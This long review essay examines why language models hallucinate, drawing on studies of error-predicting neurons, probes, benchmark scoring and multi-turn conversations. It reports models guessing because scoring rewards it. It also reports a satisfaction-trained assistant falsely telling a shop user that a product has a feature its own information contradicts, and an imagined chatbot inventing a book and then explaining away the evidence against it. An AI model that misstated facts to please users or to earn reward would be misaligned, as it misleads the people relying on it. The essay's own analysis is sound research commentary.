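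The researchers also trace the neurons to pretraining, because classifiers trained on the chat models still predicted errors in the base models, and post-training had changed these neurons relatively little. This is good evidence that the neurons' link to errors predates post-training, but weaker evidence that the tendency to comply does, since a base model mostly continues text and is not responding to a user. In the base model, the neurons may only respond to missing knowledge.

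### What happened when others looked for the neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They trained a separate classifier for each set of questions, and each classifier selected between two and nine of the model's 348,160 neurons. The classifiers still predicted errors, but better on some sets than others, with AUROC ranging from 0.61 on search queries to 0.97 on biomedical questions.

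The selection of neurons was less robust. In Gemma, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with that of neurons the method had left out. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced partly different sets. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question, though the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons with similar activity, from which the method picks a few somewhat arbitrarily.

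The figures from Cavus and colleagues give little support to their further claim that the interventions confirm a causal effect. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. When random neurons from the same layers were suppressed instead, accuracy was 48.2 and 50.4 per cent. Suppressing random neurons therefore produced more than half as large a drop on trivia, and it raised accuracy on biomedical questions by more than suppressing the selected ones lowered it. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the results can't show whether suppression replaced false answers with refusals, as the compliance theory predicts.

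Another test of transfer, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), found that hallucinations in different subjects involve different neurons. Some classifiers did worse than chance on a new subject, while law and science showed partial transfer. The paper warns that suppressing the wrong neurons could be counterproductive. This is plausible, but the researchers did not suppress any neurons. A classifier's failure on a new subject also doesn't show what its neurons do there.

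### Detecting guesses and missing confident errors

Probes that use the whole internal state often do better than those restricted to a few neurons. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested them on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia, probes at these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for the instruction-trained Mistral and 0.83 for the instruction-trained Llama, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best measure based on the model's output scores.

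A probe at the end of the question still reached 0.76 and 0.77. The model had not yet generated any of its answer, so chance in the sampling can't explain the signal. How the model has processed the question partly predicts whether it will be wrong.

The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and tested whether a probe could predict the pattern of answers. The probe identified questions that produced more than ten different answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Scattered guessing is therefore much easier to detect from a model's internal activity than a persistent error.

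*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's internal state may not distinguish a false answer from a true one if the model arrives at both in the same way. For example, a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates him with that city. The same association helps it complete a sentence about where he studied, for which the researchers accept Chicago as correct.

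They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that it depended strongly on associations with the subject. Otherwise, they classed it as "unassociated". Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

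| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The unassociated errors also had probabilities spread over many possible answers, so they should vary under repeated sampling. The associated errors had concentrated probabilities, as correct answers do, so they should tend to repeat. This matches the difference Orgad and colleagues found and helps explain why detectors miss high-certainty errors.

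Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. The states still carry some information about truth, since 0.69 is above chance. The division of errors into two kinds is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on a threshold set at the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that threshold, and with a lower one, more errors would count as associated.

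Associated errors are more common in answers about popular subjects, where users may least expect them. They made up 1 per cent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 per cent of those about the most popular. Even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common, at 34 per cent.

### Whether a probe works on a new subject

A developer can't train a chatbot's probe on every kind of question users will ask. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the model's own output scores, which require no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

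*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions separating right from wrong answers lie at right angles for different tasks, so a probe that follows one task's direction is of little use on another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it tested did no better than random on new kinds of data. This conclusion covers the methods available then, and the paper leaves open the possibility that narrower definitions of hallucination might work better.

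*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports less bleak results. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed on false answers given to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a common direction can exist even when narrower training doesn't find it. However, this probe had seen examples of every kind of falsehood in the test, so its success is little evidence of how it would do on kinds it hasn't seen.

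A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but in the middle layers they transferred well. A probe that scores almost perfectly on statements like those it was trained on may therefore have learned something other than truth.

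### A sign of ignorance that the model doesn't always use

A chat version of Gemma gave false answers even though a sign of uncertainty was present inside the model before it answered. Such a signal helps users only if it changes what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the model that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, even after removing all the questions the model declined to answer. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

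Asking the model directly may not help. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but was occasionally right. Part of this gain follows from how that type is defined, because the most frequent answer is always wrong. The researchers suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

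Cheang and colleagues tried to make the signal usable by training Llama to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28 per cent of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

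If the first set of rates held across all 12,293 prompts, this training would roughly reduce false answers from 8,787 to about 2,340 and correct answers from 3,506 to about 2,470. Accuracy among the remaining answers would rise from 29 to 51 per cent. Associated errors, which resemble knowledge in the model's internal processing, would grow from 16 to 43 per cent of the remaining false answers.

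## How later training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a reason why a model may answer a question even when its internal state suggests it doesn't know the answer. Most tests of language models give zero for both "I don't know" and a false answer. A developer who keeps the version with the best test results will therefore tend to keep one that guesses. This would help explain why errors on rare facts survive post-training.

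### What a guess is worth

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers, because at least one other response has some chance of scoring.

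A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

The tester can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$ by setting the penalty at $k = t/(1-t)$. The table gives the expected scores of two answers at different thresholds, where a threshold of zero is plain right-or-wrong scoring.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer with 60% confidence | Random guess at a birthday |
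|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −8.97 |

With a threshold of 75 per cent, the first answer has a 60 per cent chance of gaining one point and a 40 per cent chance of losing three, which comes to −0.6, so declining is better. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 matches a threshold of about 67 per cent.)

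"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also compares two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose both can answer 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test, and B guesses on the other 400 and gets a tenth of them right. If the test gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for false ones, B scores 640 and A scores 600. If the test deducts a point for each false answer, B's 360 false answers lower its score to 280, while A still scores 600.

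These calculations assume that the model is well calibrated. A model that assigns a 95 per cent probability to a false answer would still answer at every threshold in the table. Penalties can therefore discourage guesses but do little to prevent the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

### Ten benchmarks and a proposed change

To see how common plain scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems to fix, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields.

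The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination, but they didn't test how the graders apply the instructions.

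Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but they matter more than their number suggests because OpenAI and Google publish results on several of them when they release a model. Some tests do reward abstention. For example, HELM's wider collection includes a question in which a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell.

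Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored. The instructions for each question would give a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers, and "I don't know" would score zero. Some exams for people penalise wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that test instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, because a hidden penalty for wrong answers favours models that often abstain if it is large and models that often guess if it is small. If the threshold is explicit, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

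"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a separate hallucination test isn't enough. A developer can use one test to remove a habit such as starting too many replies with "Certainly", because removing it doesn't affect other scores. But teaching a model to decline to answer lowers its score on nearly every test that gives no credit for abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

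The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, and a benchmark doesn't train a model by itself. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under two scoring rules and compare the results. A model might also learn to guess in exams and decline to answer in conversation, if the prompt contains cues that distinguish the two. Experiments that use the score as the training signal provide better evidence.

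### Right-or-wrong rewards in training for reasoning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program rewards the response if the answer matches a key, and training makes rewarded responses more probable. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects abstention. They trained four small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

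The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer. In one, a number is erased from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers begin with 1, so the only answer is 7. Without this detail, 37 also fits, because the numbers from 27 to 44 give the same average when 37 is removed. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers, although nothing in the problem supports this, and answered 37.

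The instruction-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters declined to answer 30 per cent of a set of 600 unanswerable word problems before the training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 per cent or less. The scoring argument predicts this result, since declining earned the same reward as a wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 per cent on problems from a 2023 competition. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 4 per cent of the unanswerable word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples to learn to decline.

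The effect seemed to carry over to other subjects. After training on mathematics alone, the Qwen model declined 99 per cent of factual questions with no answer, such as where all the aliens are. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their test were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well. They would need to add factual questions with known answers to rule this out.

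The new mixture also leaves a reason to guess when a question has an answer. Suppose a model estimates a 10 per cent chance that a problem is unanswerable and, if it isn't, a 30 per cent chance of solving it. Declining earns the reward 10 per cent of the time and answering earns it 27 per cent of the time. The training therefore teaches a model to spot faulty questions, which is different from declining a good question, such as one about an obscure person's birthday, for lack of knowledge.

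Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more than others. But reasoning also removes some errors, such as miscounted letters, because a model can work out the count by writing out intermediate steps. Those steps can't supply a date that the model never learned, yet right-or-wrong rewards encourage it to answer in both cases.

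### Judges who can't check the answer

Many requests have no answer key, so developers train models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Some developers use another language model as the judge. A judge who has the facts can mark down a false answer, but a judge without them has to rely on how the answer reads, and a specific, confident answer often reads better than an admission of ignorance.

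In an invented example, a judge compares a guess with "I don't know" and prefers the guess unless she notices that it is false, which she does for 30 per cent of false answers. A guess with only a 10 per cent chance of being right then wins 73 per cent of the time. The same guess would earn 0.1 points on average in a right-or-wrong test, so a judge who rarely catches errors can reward guessing much more strongly than a benchmark does.

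In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for user satisfaction changes a model's claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a user who wants a certain feature but can see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied what they told the assistant about the cheapest one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that this product had the feature.

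| What the assistant's information said | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second row is a hallucination caused by missing knowledge, and the third contradicts what the assistant could read. Meanwhile, the share of responses that got the evaluators' top rating rose to more than 80 per cent, an increase that Liang and colleagues give as 48 per cent.

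Liang and colleagues also asked the model a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it gave to the feature being present. After the training, the model's claims followed these probabilities much less closely. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them. If so, post-training can weaken the link between a model's internal signs of uncertainty and what it writes. The multiple-choice probability is only an indirect measure of those signs, since it is also an output.

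Liang and colleagues say that training increased false claims substantially more when the information was missing than when it was negative. The increase was larger in percentage points (64 versus 56) but smaller in relative terms, because the rate roughly quadrupled when the information was missing and grew almost sixfold when it was negative.

The shop is also an extreme setting, because the user wants to hear good news about the cheapest product. The researchers report that claims without evidence became 56 per cent more frequent there. The increase was only about 9 per cent on 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, and about 4 per cent on political questions. A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

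The experiment can't distinguish whether evaluators preferred confident wording or good news. They may have given high ratings because they believed the product had the feature, regardless of tone. A cleaner test would show evaluators the same false claim in confident and hesitant wording and compare the ratings.

Automated graders can also reward long bluffs, even when an answer key exists. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as graders sometimes marked long wrong answers as correct, including in mathematics.

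Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help either. When Liang and colleagues tried this, claims without evidence became more frequent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less frequent in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers, while empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements increased.

### Example answers with facts the model lacks

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example questions and answers. The people who write these examples can look up facts that the model never learned in pretraining. An example containing such a fact trains the model to give a specific answer when it lacks the information to support one. Thousands of these examples could teach it a habit of answering without the relevant information, even if every example is true.

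In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested fine-tuning on new information. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, the hallucination rate can fall at first and rise later. This may be because a model first learns the format of the answers, which helps it use the facts it already has, and only afterwards memorises the unfamiliar ones. If so, stopping the training early would avoid much of the later rise.

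Before training, a developer can also ask the model each question in the examples several times. If it never gives the right answer, she can drop the example or replace the answer with "I don't know". Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked in a similar way, but it also led Llama to give many fewer right answers.

### Models that learned to decline

Post-training has also reduced some kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that training on preferences from people or other models has made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This can happen even when judges can't check answers, because they are more likely to recognise a popular myth than a wrong date in an obscure person's biography.

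Measuring progress requires a test that counts errors and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The models have no access to search, and the instructions say to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A language model then sorts the answers into $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. The main measures are

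$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A hallucination rate of 80 per cent means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 80 per cent of the time and otherwise declines or answers partly correctly. It doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all the model's answers are false. A third measure, the index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by one point, which matches a confidence threshold of 50 per cent.

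The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with later ones from Artificial Analysis. The figures for wrong answers and several of the hallucination rates are calculated from the other measures, so they may be off by a few points. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
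| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

GPT-5.5 has both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5. It answered 37 per cent of all questions wrongly, down from 49, but the share it failed to get right, whether by answering wrongly or declining, fell proportionally more, from 61 to 43 per cent. It also declined less often. A user would see fewer false answers from GPT-5.5, but when it can't answer a question correctly, it is slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a false answer instead of declining.

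The two Gemini models had almost the same accuracy, but the newer one gave just over half as many wrong answers. A developer can evidently make a model guess much less without its losing much knowledge, although these scores don't show what Google changed.

How often a model guesses also seems to be a stable property of the model. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, and the standard deviation of each model's index was below 0.005, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1. If the outcome of each question (a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention) were random on every run, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.008 to 0.012, depending on how often the model answers. The outcome was therefore probably the same each time on most questions, even if the content of the wrong answers varied.

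In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its index of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points if only correct answers counted, but Carbon leads by eight when each wrong answer loses a point. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two imaginary models, except that Fable 5.1 may also have learned more facts.

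A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but it can have answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly, because its index was not among the top three. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

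These rates don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and used the results of leading models to keep the set difficult. Many everyday questions are easier, and many chatbots can search the web.

Scoring can't fully explain why some models guess more than others. Developers face much the same benchmarks, yet some have released models that decline to answer far more often. The incentive to guess has also begun to change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in its general index of model intelligence, where a wrong guess now lowers a model's score more than an abstention does.

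## How a conversation pushes a model to answer instead of asking or declining

AA-Omniscience scores a model's single reply to each question. In a conversation, a model can also ask what the user means, point out a mistake in the question, or withdraw something it wrote earlier, rather than only answer or decline. Chatbots seem to do these things too rarely.

In Wittgenstein's terms, one could claim that over a whole dialogue models lean towards language games, such as small talk, in which a smooth reply counts as a good move. In medical diagnosis or cross-examination, a good move is often a question, a check or a retraction. A model that replies as if making small talk when the user needs a diagnosis will produce false statements that fit the conversation well.

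The claim in this section is that once a model has answered, it becomes less likely to ask, correct or decline later in the conversation. This is an interpretation of several measured behaviours, and none of the studies below was designed to test it. It goes further than the observation that models guess. If a model guessed equally often at every turn, whatever came before, a test of single questions would capture the problem.

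### How a false premise can grow

Suppose a minor poet called Mary Holt published one book, in 1931, and nothing afterwards. A user asks a chatbot why Holt stopped writing after her second book. The chatbot replies that bad reviews of the second book discouraged her, though no such book exists. It could have asked which book the user meant or replied that it had information about only one.

Next the user asks for the title, and the chatbot gives "Salt and Harbour", published in 1936. It has now invented a detail based on the false premise. It could still have declined to answer, because it had no title to report.

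The user then writes that she can't find the book in the library catalogue. This is evidence that the book doesn't exist, and it gives the chatbot its best chance to correct the mistake. Instead, the chatbot explains away the missing entry by saying that Holt had the book printed privately in a small edition, which catalogues often miss. Each reply follows naturally from the conversation so far, and the user's only mistake was in her first message.

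Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a dialogue-level lean. If the chatbot has a 40 per cent chance of catching the false premise at each of the three points, the premise goes uncaught about 22 per cent of the time ($0.6^3$). If, as the claim holds, accepting the premise once lowers the later chances, here to 10 per cent, it goes uncaught about 49 per cent of the time ($0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$).

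### How seldom models ask

Researchers who study conversation use "common ground" to mean the knowledge and assumptions that participants share. People build it with small moves such as asking "Do you mean the head girl?" or saying "I see". *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) calls these moves grounding acts and counts three kinds: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

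"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compared GPT-3.5 with people in 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message itself. On average, its messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up or clarifying question. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28 per cent of their messages and a clarifying question in 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11 per cent and never asked for clarification.

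The person and the model were responding to the same words, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more, it asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its messages. That was well above the human rate, but the model still often asked in different places from the human supporters. It is therefore easier to make a model ask more often than to make it ask at the right moment. Further training on preferences made the models match people less well, as one would expect if judges reward direct answers.

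In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages in real chatbot conversations from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns and wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent in MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

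The abstract describes the models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but this compares chatbots with their own users, who asked for clarification in 6 per cent of turns. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ asked in only 2 per cent of theirs, the same rate as the chatbots, so a low rate of questions is not enough to show a bias. The users' corrections are better evidence, because the human assistants rarely needed correcting even though they rarely asked. But the tasks differed between the collections, and people may have made vaguer requests to the chatbots.

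The researchers also built a test from about 1,700 opening messages in WildChat. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly handled 96 per cent of the messages that needed no question, but asked the expected kind of question on only about 2 per cent of the rest. Some of these failures are defensible, because the researchers chose the messages by forecasting whether the user would later have to clarify, correct or add something. "I need to remove a heart" clearly calls for a question, but the researchers also included "What causes tailbone pain?", for which a list of common causes would be a decent reply.

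Misunderstandings also cluster. In WildChat, 12 per cent of users' first turns showed signs of one, such as a correction or a rephrased request. After such a turn, the chance of another on the next turn was 30 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but it could arise without one failure causing the next. If a fifth of conversations were difficult and had a 40 per cent chance of a correction at every turn, while the others had a 5 per cent chance, the overall rate would be 12 per cent and the rate after a correction would be about 28 per cent.

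### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

An experiment can avoid this problem by using the same tasks in both conditions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model a complete instruction with revealing it piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the piecemeal version, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers one at a time. A model that answers before reading about the melting will get three hours, but the right answer is five.

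The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries, and ran each one ten times per condition. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces were put into a single message, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over just two messages was enough to lower performance.

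In Laban and colleagues' programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 31 out of 100 when they first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Problems that prompt an early attempt may be harder for other reasons, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that guessing early lowers the score. But the answers also got longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. The researchers infer that the models keep assumptions from earlier attempts after the user has supplied the real information.

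An assumption of this kind resembles a hallucination because nothing the user wrote supports it. But most of the tasks measure failed programs and wrong calculations, which are only indirect evidence about false statements of fact.

The experiment also shows that chance and a stable cause can both contribute to errors. The researchers measured a model's aptitude by its score in the best tenth of runs, and its unreliability by the gap between the best and worst tenths. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. One can therefore predict that giving instructions this way will lower performance, but not which run will fail.

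Lowering the temperature helped much less in multi-turn conversations than with a single message. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the instructions came all at once. When they came in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Real systems keep a little randomness even at zero, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

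### False premises and mistaken users

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about paintings and research papers. Some of the items were invented, and the others were real but little known, such as works that lesser-known artists had shown in local galleries. The models declined more often when the item was invented, which suggests that they don't simply accept whatever a question presupposes.

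The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to make guessing worthwhile. This fits the "known entity" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which make the model less likely to decline when a name is familiar. The explanation suggests that a false premise is most dangerous when it concerns something real. A question about a real poet's nonexistent second book should draw a false answer more often than one about a nonexistent poet, although the test didn't include such questions.

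Fan and colleagues also found that models declined much more often in this quiz than when they wrote long, open-ended answers. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that the type of activity affects whether a model declines. But the questions also differed, and the prompts for long answers told the models to support their factual claims with citations, which may have discouraged them from declining. A better comparison would be to ask models for the same obscure fact in a quiz and in an essay.

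*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) uses word associations to explain why models accept false premises. Certain words in a prompt make a false answer more probable, and a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association. For example, mentioning "The Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to appear in the answer. This explanation doesn't require models to have any tendency to please the user.

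Models may agree with mistaken users for the same reason, since a user who insists on a false claim adds text that supports it. Shaikh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that mirroring a user's views may be related to presuming common ground, but they didn't test the idea. Experiments by Gao and colleagues hint at a connection, because amplifying one set of neurons made models both accept more false premises and abandon more correct answers when challenged.

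A model's accuracy can fall after a challenge even if the model has no bias towards agreement. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" If the model changes 30 per cent of its answers regardless of whether they are right, it abandons 24 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. Even if all six wrong answers become correct, its score falls to 62. To show a bias towards agreement, a researcher would have to name a specific alternative in the challenge and check whether the model adopts it more often than when the same alternative appears without the user's endorsement.

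### Defending an earlier mistake

In the example about Mary Holt, the chatbot defends its earlier answer when the user reports evidence against it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87 per cent.

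A hypothetical model that begins by writing that 97 is not a prime number may then claim that 97 is 7 times 14 to justify this. The same model may correctly answer 98 when asked separately what 7 times 14 is. In that case, the false multiplication comes from the need to support the first sentence rather than from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing.

The percentages are good evidence of recognition only if the models rarely label true claims false, since a model that labeled every claim false would identify all its mistakes. The models also date from 2023. A model that reasons before answering has more chances to detect the problem, though its reasoning can also build on an early error.

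HalluHard tests newer models in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming, and a second language model then plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. An automated judge splits the answers into single claims, except in programming, and looks up the cited sources to check that they exist and support the claims, reading full papers where it can.

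Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60 per cent without web search and 30 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 54 and 38 per cent. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a true statement counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it. Hallucination rates changed little with temperature.

In the three subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more frequent in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and report that 3 to 20 per cent of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later. With so few reappearing, repetition can explain only part of the increase.

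Later questions may also have asked about finer details, which are rarer in training text. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, which the researchers attribute to the questions narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function. A change in the questions could likewise raise the rate in law or medicine. Researchers could test this by asking the model the third question in a new conversation, reworded to make sense alone.

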